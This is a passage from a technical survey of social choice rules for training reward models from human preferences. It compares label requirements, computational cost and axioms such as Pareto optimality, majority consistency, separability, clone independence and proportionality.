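The two papers do agree that a more expressive model does not remove the conflict between voters. Part of the analysis by Dong and colleagues applies even when the majorities form no cycle. In the six-candidate example, no rewards can match all the two-thirds majorities among a, b and c at once, so the agreement cost is positive even though the majority ranking is consistent. The polynomial construction relies on the same conflict between vote shares.

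The PO failures that Hollender and Kraiczy construct all come from the agreement cost, because the features distinguish every candidate. Coarser features would not help, because merging c and c′ would give them equal rewards, and PO requires c′ to have the higher reward.

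## How much feedback and computation do these rules need, and do they scale to neural reward models?

PO and PMC concern what the voters prefer, but a developer usually has only a sample of their answers. How many answers a rule needs depends on whether it uses the vote shares on each pair, the direction of each majority, or the list of unanimous pairs.

### Labels for every majority

Suppose that a share 1/2 + γ of the population prefers a to b, and that s people drawn at random each label the pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the chance that the sample ties or has the wrong majority is at most exp(−2sγ²). With N pairs, the chance of at least one such error is at most N times as large. Setting that product equal to a tolerated error probability δ gives

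s = ln(N/δ) / (2γ²),

where γ is the value for the closest vote. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) the logarithm is about 11.5.

| Closest majority | γ | Labels per pair | Labels in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | about 2,300 | 11.4 million |
| 70% | 0.2 | 144 | 713,000 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 36 | 178,000 |

The bound somewhat overestimates the number of labels needed. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1,800 labels per pair for a 55 per cent majority and 105 for a 70 per cent majority.

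Preference data sets often hold only one label per pair. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair of the 100 candidates, about 1,485 of the 4,950 labels would contradict the majority.

The number of labels needed per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, N, but the number of pairs grows quadratically. Learning every majority among 2,000 candidates takes 219 labels per pair if every majority is at least 70 per cent, or about 438 million labels in all. If the candidates are four responses to each of 500 prompts, and only responses to the same prompt are compared, there are 3,000 pairs, which need about 414,000 labels in all.

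A developer can save labels by stopping early on pairs with a clear majority. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives nearly optimal algorithms for choosing comparisons one after another when some pairs are noisier than others. If the majority graph has no cycles, the developer can also skip most pairs by inserting each candidate into a sorted list. For 100 candidates, this takes votes on at most 573 pairs, or about 67,000 labels with 70 per cent majorities. But a cycle would make the sorted order unreliable, and the skipped pairs might include some on which voters are unanimous.

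Small populations need fewer labels, because nobody has to answer the same question twice. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, use a bound for sampling without replacement that shrinks as the sample approaches the whole population. With 1,000 voters and 55 per cent majorities, it reduces the number of labels per pair from 2,300 to about 700. In one of their experiments, ten voters compared four alternatives, so there were only 60 different questions, but the theory for sampling with replacement still required 6,576 labels.

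Feedback is easiest to collect when the voters are written principles applied by a judge model. With three principles and 4,950 pairs, the model makes 14,850 judgments. If it answers consistently, these determine the majority preference on every pair and show which pairs are unanimous.

### What a sample can show about unanimity

A sample of voters cannot confirm unanimity, because a single dissenter outside the sample would disprove it. A sample can only put a lower limit on the share of the population that agrees. If that share is p, then s sampled voters all agree with probability pˢ, which is below 5 per cent when p is less than about 1 − 3/s. Thirty unanimous labels on a pair therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least about 90 per cent of the population agrees, and 300 show that at least about 99 per cent agrees. For the limits to hold on all 4,950 pairs at once with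 the same confidence, 11.5 must replace the 3 in the formula.

LCPO needs a list of the unanimous pairs, but it can tolerate some of this uncertainty. If people label accurately, every pair that is unanimous in the population is also unanimous in the sample, so a rule that respects all the sample's unanimous pairs satisfies PO for the whole population, however small the sample is. However, some of the listed pairs may not be unanimous in the population, and these impose extra constraints. With five labels per pair and 70 per cent majorities throughout, about 830 of the 4,950 pairs would by chance be unanimous for the majority's choice, and about 12 more for the minority's choice.

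Those 12 pairs would break PMC, and constraints that contradict each other would leave LCPO with no output. Ten labels per pair are enough to be 95 per cent confident that no pair has a unanimous sample against the majority. The remaining false constraints agree with the majority, so they don't rule out a feasible majority ranking.

Labelling mistakes have the opposite effect, which gets worse as the sample grows. If 2 per cent of labels are mistakes, five labels on a truly unanimous pair all agree 90 per cent of the time, but 144 labels all agree only about 5 per cent of the time. A developer who collected enough labels to learn every majority would therefore lose most of the protection that PO offers.

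Treating any pair with at least 95 per cent agreement as unanimous would allow for the slips, but such pairs can form a cycle. For example, suppose twenty voters rank twenty candidates by following the same list, each starting at a different point and wrapping around at the end. Every candidate then beats the next one in the list by 19 votes to 1, and the last beats the first by the same score.

### Whole rankings and features

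The bound on majority errors still holds when the same people label every pair, so the developer could ask 144 voters to each rank all 100 candidates. Sorting takes each voter at most 573 comparisons, or about 83,000 labels in total instead of 713,000, because the remaining preferences can be inferred if each voter is consistent. This approach also works when majorities form cycles. If the voters' rankings are feasible, the unanimous pairs can never contradict each other, since every voter's ranking satisfies them all. At a minute per comparison, however, each voter would need more than nine hours.

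George and Dimitrakakis use the same consistency differently. If voters have complete rankings, the share who prefer a to c cannot exceed the share who prefer a to b plus the share who prefer b to c, so labels on two pairs narrow the range for the third. In simulations with ten voters and no repeated questions, using this constraint reduced the number of labels needed, and methods that chose the next pair adaptively did better than sampling all pairs equally.

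Features can reduce the number of comparisons much further if voters' preferences are linear in them. With 100 candidates and two features, there are at most 9,900 feasible rankings, arranged around a circle of possible weight directions. Each answer can rule out about half of the remaining rankings, so 14 well-chosen questions identify a voter's complete ranking. The 144 voters would then need to give only about 2,000 labels in total. More generally, *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) cites a result by Jamieson and Nowak that ranking N items in a d-dimensional space takes on the order of d log² N adaptively chosen comparisons.

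The saving depends on having few features. With 768 features and 100 candidates in general position, every ranking is feasible, so any method needs at least 525 yes-or-no answers in the worst case to identify the right one.

Features also let a rule pool labels from different pairs, because the share of linear voters who prefer a to b depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors. In the six-candidate example, all six pairs among a, a′, b and b′ differ only along the first axis, so their labels can all be used to estimate one vote share. This works only if annotators label close pairs as accurately as distant ones.

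Ge and colleagues suggest completing each voter's ranking with a fitted parameter vector, but this also works less well when each voter labels few pairs. Twenty labelled pairs constrain a vector of 768 numbers in at most 20 directions. The usual remedy, a quadratic penalty, sets the vector to zero in the other directions, so the predictions for many pairs would be little better than guesses. Errors also accumulate when the developer looks for unanimity. If the predictions for 100 voters are each correct 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all 100 will be correct on a truly unanimous pair only 0.6 per cent of the time.

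Another approach is to estimate the distribution of voter types without learning any individual's vector. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions on a linear model, two comparisons per annotator identify this distribution completely. The distribution determines the vote on every pair, including pairs that nobody compared. However, this result assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many annotators a developer would need.

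### Rules that can tolerate wrong majorities

The Kemeny rule can tolerate a wrong majority on close pairs, because reversing a close majority adds few disagreements. George and Dimitrakakis use this to bound the number of labels needed without assuming how close the votes are. Suppose the developer accepts a ranking that contradicts, on average, up to ten percentage points more of the voters per pair than the best ranking does. For 100 candidates at 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 2,440 labels per pair, or 12 million in all. The bound was loose in their simulations.

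The ranking itself may still be far from the Kemeny ranking. Suppose three of five voters have the same ranking and the other two have its exact reverse. If one of the three doesn't answer, every pair ties at two votes each, and a tie-breaking rule could return the complete reverse of the right ranking. George and Dimitrakakis prove that missing one voter can have this effect with any number of voters and alternatives above two. The reversed ranking adds little total disagreement, since one vote decides each pair.

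The Borda count, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training follows when rewards are unconstrained, needs far fewer labels than learning every majority, because every comparison that includes a candidate adds information about its average success, whoever the opponent is. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that finding the best k of n items takes a number of comparisons that grows as n log n/Δ², where Δ is the difference in average success between the kth and (k+1)th best items. Learning every majority takes a number that grows as n² log n/γ². Shah and Wainwright's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 3,000, so their result is more useful for its growth rate than for planning a labeling budget.

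Shah and Wainwright call their method Copeland counting, but it counts every comparison an item wins. It therefore ranks items by Borda score, which may not match the majority-based Copeland ranking. In the example with five people voting on colours, it would put red first instead of blue.

### Computation at 2,000 candidates

Copeland scores are easy to compute once the votes are collected. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives the computation as proportional to the square of the number of candidates, since it takes one pass over the table of pairwise results. The Kemeny rule is hard to compute even with few voters. Madarasi (2026) proves in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that the problem is NP-complete for three voters.

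The table compares the rules for 500 prompts with four responses each and 768 features.

| Rule | Computation | Unknowns | Small batches? | Can train the features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on individual votes | Gradient descent on a convex loss | 768 | Yes | Yes |
| Majority labels | Gradient descent on a convex loss | 768 | Yes | Yes |
| Soft Kemeny, soft Copeland | Gradient descent on a non-convex loss | 768 | Yes | Yes |
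| LP2 | One linear program | 4,768 | No | No |
| LP3 | One linear program | Up to 7,768 | Only without slack | Only without slack |
| LCPO | Up to 1,999,000 linear programs | 768 each | No | No |

For majority labels, each pass over the data computes 2,000 rewards, using about 1.5 million multiplications, and then does a short calculation for each pair. Fitting can take many passes when candidates are close together, because it has to lengthen θ. If PMC is the only goal, the single linear program that tests whether the majority ranking is feasible can replace this procedure, because any solution produces that ranking.

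LCPO would take 23 days in the worst case at one second per program. Testing several candidates for the same position in parallel would help, but the rule has to fill the positions in order. Much of the computation is also spent ranking responses to different prompts against each other, which no annotator does. A developer could instead fill the positions one prompt at a time, with at most six tests per prompt for four responses and 3,000 programs in all. PO would still hold because every program includes all the unanimous pairs. But the order of the prompts would matter, since the early ones would restrict θ for the later ones.

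The slack programs of Nasipuri and colleagues grow with the data. LP2 took less than two seconds on 100 topics with 100 features and about five minutes on 500 topics with 768 features. If annotators had compared all pairs of the 2,000 candidates, the constraints would contain about 1.5 billion feature differences, which would take up 12 gigabytes in double precision. Nasipuri and colleagues list an efficient approximation for large numbers of candidates as an open problem.

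### Frozen features and trainable ones

Linear programs need all the candidates' feature vectors at once, and the vectors must stay fixed while the solver runs. This is practical with frozen features, because the developer can run the language model once on each response and store the result. If the developer trains the features together with the last layer, every update to the network changes the feature vectors and therefore the set of feasible rankings, so LCPO would have to start again each time.

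A loss that sums a separate term for each comparison avoids this problem. The developer draws a small batch of pairs, computes their rewards, and backpropagates through the whole network. Bradley–Terry training, majority labels and the soft losses all work this way, as does the hinge-loss part of LP3 without the slack.

Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy, which equalises the lengths and directions of the comparisons, scales only in part to neural reward models. To equalise lengths, a developer can divide each reward gap by the distance between the two feature vectors, working within a batch. Equalising directions involves weighting comparisons by how many others point the same way, which requires the full data set, and the weights go out of date as the features change. The network could also alter the distances during training, which the theorem does not cover.

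For majority labels, the PMC guarantee partly carries over to neural networks. The proof by Ge and colleagues requires only that the model can produce the majority ranking and scale up its rewards. A flexible enough network can produce the ranking, and a linear last layer allows the scaling. As with linear rewards, a total loss below ln 2 guarantees the majority ranking. But gradient descent may not find parameters that reach this threshold, which is very demanding on a large data set. With 600,000 pairs, the average loss would have to be below about 0.000001, so the network would have to fit nearly every label with great confidence.

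LCPO's output can also serve as training labels. Its ranking of 2,000 candidates gives 1,999 neighbouring pairs, and any reward model that fits them with a total loss below ln 2 reproduces the ranking and satisfies PO on the data. But a network that can fit any ranking of its training responses doesn't need LCPO's feasibility tests, because it could learn the Copeland ranking directly. LCPO is therefore most useful for a linear layer on frozen features. A developer could train the whole network in the usual way, freeze all but the last layer, and refit that layer with LCPO, though the features would still reflect what the first round of training emphasised.

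### What has been tried on language models

None of the papers that propose these rules uses them to train a language model as a reward model, and no one else seems to have published such a test. Nasipuri and colleagues came closest, using a linear layer on frozen sentence vectors.

Majority labels are probably the most widely used in practice. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments reduce several annotators' votes to a majority label before fitting the reward, treating the vote shares as noise. This suggests that the method trains without difficulty at scale. It doesn't show whether the trained rewards satisfy the axioms, because developers need the individual votes to check whether a reward reverses a unanimous preference.

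## Which other axioms do these rules give up?

Developers rarely collect all their votes at once. They may hire a second group of annotators months after the first, or in another country, and then train on the combined data. Separability requires that if each group alone would have produced the same ranking, the combined data produces it too. The Kemeny rule has this property, but Ge and colleagues prove that the Copeland rule and LCPO do not. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) defines a version for reward models that also score unseen responses. It requires that if training on every sufficiently large subset of voters gives one response a reward that exceeds another's by some margin, training on the whole population does too.

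### Merging two groups of annotators

The proof by Ge and colleagues uses seven candidates and two groups of voters:

| Group | Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | a, g, d, e, f, b, c |
| First | 2 | b, a, c, e, d, g, f |
| First | 3 | b, a, e, d, f, g, c |
| First | 4 | c, e, f, g, b, a, d |
| First | 5 | d, c, f, g, b, e, a |
| Second | 6 | a, d, b, f, c, g, e |
| Second | 7 | b, a, e, d, c, g, f |
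| Second | 8 | c, a, e, b, f, g, d |

The Copeland scores of candidates a to g are 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 in the first group and 6, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 in the second. With ties broken alphabetically, both groups have the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g. But in the combined group of eight, b beats every other candidate by five votes to three. It scores 6 and a scores 5, so b comes first.

The Copeland score does not reflect how close each contest was. In the first group, b beats a by four votes to one but loses to f and g by three votes to two. In the second group, b loses to a by a single vote and beats f and g unanimously. When the votes are combined, b beats f and g, and it also beats a because its large win in the first group outweighs its narrow loss in the second. If the candidates' features are seven unit vectors, every ranking is feasible and LCPO gives the same outputs as Copeland.

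The Kemeny rule, which sums disagreements over voters, avoids the contradiction because it already ranks b above a in the first group.

### Why majority consistency and separability lead to Kemeny

Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny is the only rule that treats all candidates alike, satisfies a version of separability that allows for tied rankings, and meets a Condorcet condition. Their condition forbids placing a candidate directly above one that beats it by majority. It is stricter than PMC, and Copeland's ranking of the first group violates it by placing a directly above b.

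PMC alone leads to the same rule among rules that add up one penalty per voter for each possible ranking and choose the ranking with the lowest total. The argument for free rewards has two steps.

First, suppose a group of voters whose votes tie on every pair gives one ranking a lower total penalty than another. If we add enough copies of this group to a few voters whose majority ranking is the second one, no majority changes, but the first ranking ends up with the lower total, which violates PMC. So a group that ties on every pair must give every ranking the same total penalty.

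Next, suppose two voters have the rankings a > b > x > y and y > x > a > b. They agree on a over b and tie on every other pair. Many copies of these two voters, plus a few others, can make any ranking with a above b the majority ranking, so all such rankings must have the same total penalty against the two voters' rankings. The rule can therefore only add a fixed penalty for each voter's preference between two candidates that it reverses. If the rule treats candidates alike, this penalty is the same for every pair, and the rule is the Kemeny rule.

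A developer who wants both PMC and separability from an ordinary sum of penalties therefore has few options when rewards are unrestricted. With linear rewards, the Kemeny rule keeps both properties but can reverse a unanimous preference.

### Adding Pareto optimality to Kemeny

One repair is to choose the ranking with the fewest disagreements among those that respect all unanimous pairs. Ge and colleagues show that this rule violates separability. Their proof reuses the twenty-candidate example, in which every reward must violate at least one of seven inequalities between parameters. Violating θ₁ > θ₂ reverses only one pair, candidates 1 and 2, while violating any of the other six reverses three pairs.

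The first group is the six voters from that example. They all prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, and each breaks a different one of the other inequalities, so the rule must break one of those others too. The six voters' rankings tie for the fewest disagreements, and we can suppose the tie-breaking order picks the first voter's ranking, which breaks θ₂ > θ₃.

The second group has three voters. Two share the first voter's ranking, and the third violates only θ₁ > θ₂. The majority ranking is again the first voter's, so the rule outputs it for this group too.

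When the groups merge, eight voters prefer candidate 1 and one prefers candidate 2. The preference is no longer unanimous, so the constraint no longer applies. Breaking θ₁ > θ₂ now adds 8 − 1 = 7 disagreements, while breaking θ₂ > θ₃ adds 3 × (6 − 3) = 9. The rule therefore ranks candidate 2 first, although eight of the nine voters rank candidate 1 first. This violates both majority consistency and separability.

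The difficulty arises because one dissenter in a merged group can remove a unanimity constraint that determined the result in one of the original groups.

### Counting first places

Ge and colleagues also study leximax plurality, which works like leximax Copeland but orders the candidates by how many voters rank them first. They prove that it satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. For separability, they show that if the rule passes over a candidate for some position in the combined group's list, that candidate must have been ahead of the chosen one in at least one of the separate lists, where it was already infeasible for that position.

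They do not say whether the rule satisfies PO or PMC, but small examples with free rewards show that it satisfies neither. Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and two rank c > b > a. Majorities prefer b to c and prefer both to a, so PMC requires b > c > a. Leximax plurality instead puts a first because a has the most first places. For PO, suppose every voter ranks x > z > y. Neither y nor z has any first places, so an alphabetical tie-break puts y above z, even though every voter prefers z to y.

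### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Unlike separability, which concerns changes in the voters, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) concerns changes in the candidates. It requires the order of a and b to depend only on how voters rank a and b relative to each other. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates and no restriction on voters' rankings, the only rules that satisfy both PO and IIA copy the ranking of a single fixed voter.

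PMC conflicts with IIA even more directly. Suppose three voters have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Moving c to the bottom of every ranking doesn't change how any voter ranks a against b, and it makes a > b > c the majority ranking. PMC then requires a above b, so IIA requires a above b in the original profile too. By the same argument, moving a to the bottom requires b above c, and moving b to the bottom requires c above a, so no ranking can meet all three requirements.

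Restricting the features can remove the conflict. If each candidate has a single feature, only two rankings are feasible, one the reverse of the other. An odd number of voters can then choose between them by majority, which satisfies PO, PMC and IIA without letting any one voter dictate the result. But the conflict returns if the reward can represent every order of some set of three responses.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues measured an IIA failure in a language model. They drew 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population in which 60 per cent preferred blue to red, and fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. When the choices were red and blue, standard RLHF made the model answer "blue" almost every time. When they added data on green, which everyone liked less than red, the model answered "red" almost every time, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed.

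### Near-copies of a response

In that experiment, every voter ranks green directly below red. Social choice theorists call such candidates clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding one does not change how the rule ranks the other candidates. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem is common in language models because a model often produces many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases in the data then depends on how the developer sampled responses, which has little to do with what people want.

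Ordinary Bradley–Terry training counts each paraphrase as another opponent. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer y to x, 80 per cent prefer x to z, and 65 per cent prefer y to z. With free rewards, y comes first, averaging 1.25 wins to x's 1.20. Adding a copy of z raises these averages to 1.90 for y and 2.00 for x, so x comes first.

To correct this, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) weights each response by how much of the response space lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of both responses. If x, y and z each have a weight of one third, the copy of z takes half of z's weight and y stays first. Halpern and colleagues report the resulting theorem that, with a small quadratic penalty, adding a near-copy barely changes the other rewards, and the copy gets nearly the same reward as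 the original.

The theorem assumes that vote shares change only gradually as a response changes, so near-copies must split the vote almost evenly. It therefore does not cover cases like the six-candidate example, where voters unanimously prefer one of two nearly identical responses. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the chosen feature space and distance measure, so the developer has to decide when two responses count as close.

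If there is a Condorcet winner, copies of a losing response can't change the result under a majority rule, because the winner beats the copies too. When majorities form a cycle, copies can decide the result. In the three-voter cycle above, each candidate has one win. Suppose we replace c with three paraphrases, and the voters disagree about their order so that each paraphrase beats one of the others. Then b beats all three paraphrases and has three wins, each paraphrase has two, and a still has one. Copeland therefore ranks b first. Kemeny does too, because putting b first and a last reverses only a's majority over b, apart from any majorities among the paraphrases. Paraphrasing a instead would put c first.

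### Voters who do better by staying away

Participation requires that a voter can never get a worse winner by taking part. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters, no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can guarantee this.

The seven-candidate example includes a small case in which adding a voter makes Copeland's winner worse for that voter. With only the first five voters and voter 8, candidate a comes first with four wins, more than any other candidate. If voter 6 joins, b beats every other candidate by four votes to three and takes first place, although voter 6 ranks a first and b third.

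The Borda count does not have this problem. A new voter adds more points to the current winner than to any candidate they rank below it, so only a candidate they rank above it can overtake it.

Paid annotators have little reason to stay away, so the participation axiom matters less here than in an election. But when a rule violates it, adding annotators who hold a certain view can move the learned reward away from that view, which would surprise a developer trying to make a data set more representative.

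### What happens to a minority of 49 per cent

Some researchers object that these axioms take majority rule for granted. If the same 49 per cent of annotators are in the minority on every prompt, a ranking that satisfies PMC follows the other 51 per cent every time. Similarly, if there are two written principles, a reward that satisfies PMC over all directions ignores the one with less weight.

Ordinary training gives two nearly tied responses nearly equal rewards, but this does not always protect the minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model always gives the slightly more popular response, and a tiny shift in votes would make it switch to always giving the other.

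Votes also don't record how much people care. Suppose 51 annotators barely prefer one response and 49 find it offensive. The majority's choice may give much lower average satisfaction, but the comparisons look the same as if everyone cared equally. Ordinary training does not solve this either, because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, two populations can produce identical vote shares and still differ in which response has the higher average reward, unless the chance of a vote is linear in the reward difference.

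*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that gives each group of voters influence in proportion to its size, where a group consists of everyone with the same first choice. Comparisons do not reveal these sizes exactly, but they set limits. If only 40 per cent of voters prefer red to blue, at most 40 per cent can have red as their first choice. The method finds the lowest vote share u that each response gets against any opponent, and makes the model produce response i with probability

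uᵢ / Σ uⱼ.

In the example with five people voting on colours, u is 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green. The model answers "red" 40 per cent of the time and "blue" 60 per cent, which matches the voters' first choices exactly. An exact match is not always possible, and the paper proves that with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise vote shares can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

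The paper also proves that no rule can both give every group a positive share and always choose the Condorcet winner. In the colour example, choosing blue every time leaves nothing for the two people who prefer red. A parameter β lets the developer move between the two goals. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, raising β increased from 60 to 78 per cent the chance that a voter preferred the method's choice to a random film. At the lowest setting, every film's probability of being chosen was at least 49 per cent of its share of first choices. At the highest setting, this minimum fell to zero. Standard RLHF also scored 78 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second.

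The results were less clear for language models. The tests compared the proportional method with direct preference optimisation by fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters. On synthetic questions about colours, the proportional method gave more weight to small groups but won only 62 per cent of comparisons against the original model, compared with 86 per cent for direct preference optimisation. On general prompts the differences were small, partly because another language model had to classify each response by group.

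Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead recommend maximal lotteries, which are probability distributions over responses. A response drawn from a maximal lottery beats one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Their fine-tuned model came close to these probabilities, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary response. They cite proofs that maximal lotteries satisfy versions of participation and separability suited to random choices, and are independent of clones. Halpern and colleagues note that this clone independence covers only exact clones, and that near-copies can still change the lottery.

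However, when there are two responses, maximal lotteries do nothing for a 49 per cent minority, because the majority's choice is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Maximal lotteries avoid breaking cycles arbitrarily, but only the proportional method addresses the objection about minorities.

### The case for majorities

Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend majority rule, arguing that the model should give the answer most people prefer. A random answer can also harm the person who receives it. If 10 per cent of annotators rank a dangerous response first, a proportional rule makes the model give it some of the time.

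PMC is also less severe than the objection suggests, because it constrains only the order of the rewards. A developer can satisfy it and still keep the gaps between rewards small enough that the model often produces the minority's choice. But proportionality and PMC sometimes require different orders. In the seven-voter example, a has the most first choices, but PMC ranks it last.

There is also evidence that majority methods handle hidden strength of preference relatively well. Halpern and colleagues summarise results by Gölz and colleagues for annotators whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, with reward differences multiplied by a constant η. The results concern the worst-case ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward a method achieves, so lower is better. When η is large, this ratio is at least about η for the Borda winner.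 Maximal lotteries achieve about η/2, and no rule that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a lower ratio.

Majority methods may also be harder to manipulate than ordinary RLHF. In the film test, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite on average by 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under a method that approximates maximal lotteries, and about 0.001 under the proportional method with β = 1.

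Dai and Fleisig argue that the axioms worth having depend on the decision. They doubt that majority consistency has a clear meaning for reward models, which score many responses rather than elect a single winner. The choice of axioms may also reasonably differ between prompts. A majority, or even a near-unanimous vote, seems a sensible way to rule out dangerous instructions, but there is less reason for 51 per cent of annotators to settle how a model writes about a contested moral question.

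### Rules and axioms compared

In the table below, "free" means that each candidate has its own reward and every pair has the same number of votes. "Proved" means that the rule always satisfies the axiom in that setting, and "refuted" means that a counterexample exists. A counterexample with free rewards also applies to linear rewards, because features can give each candidate its own parameter, but a proof for free rewards does not cover linear rewards. The table omits IIA, which every rule in it violates, and the soft losses, whose properties depend on their settings.

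With linear rewards, the majority-label loss satisfies PMC but not majority consistency, as the following example shows. Suppose four responses are at unit vectors, and the majorities of five voters prefer P1 to P2 and P3, P2 to P3 and P4, P3 to P4, and P4 to P1. Two more responses, A′ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and A = (−e, 0, 0, e, 1) with e very small, have a fifth feature that every voter values highly. Three of the five voters prefer P4 to P1, and they rank A first. But the cycle makes the loss put P1 above P4 by about ln 3, so A falls below A′.

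| Rule | Rewards | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Separability | Robust to near-copies | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Free | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Proved |
| Bradley–Terry | Linear | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Not established | Refuted | Not established |
| Bradley–Terry with clone weights | Free | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Proved | Proved, if vote shares change gradually | Proved |
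| Majority labels (Copeland) | Free | Proved | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Majority labels | Linear | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| LCPO | Linear | Proved | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| LP2, including slack | Linear plus slack | Proved | Proved | Proved | Not established | Refuted | Refuted |
| Kemeny | Free | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Refuted |
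| Kemeny | Linear | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Refuted |
| Kemeny subject to PO | Linear | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Leximax plurality | Linear | Refuted | Refuted | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Proved |
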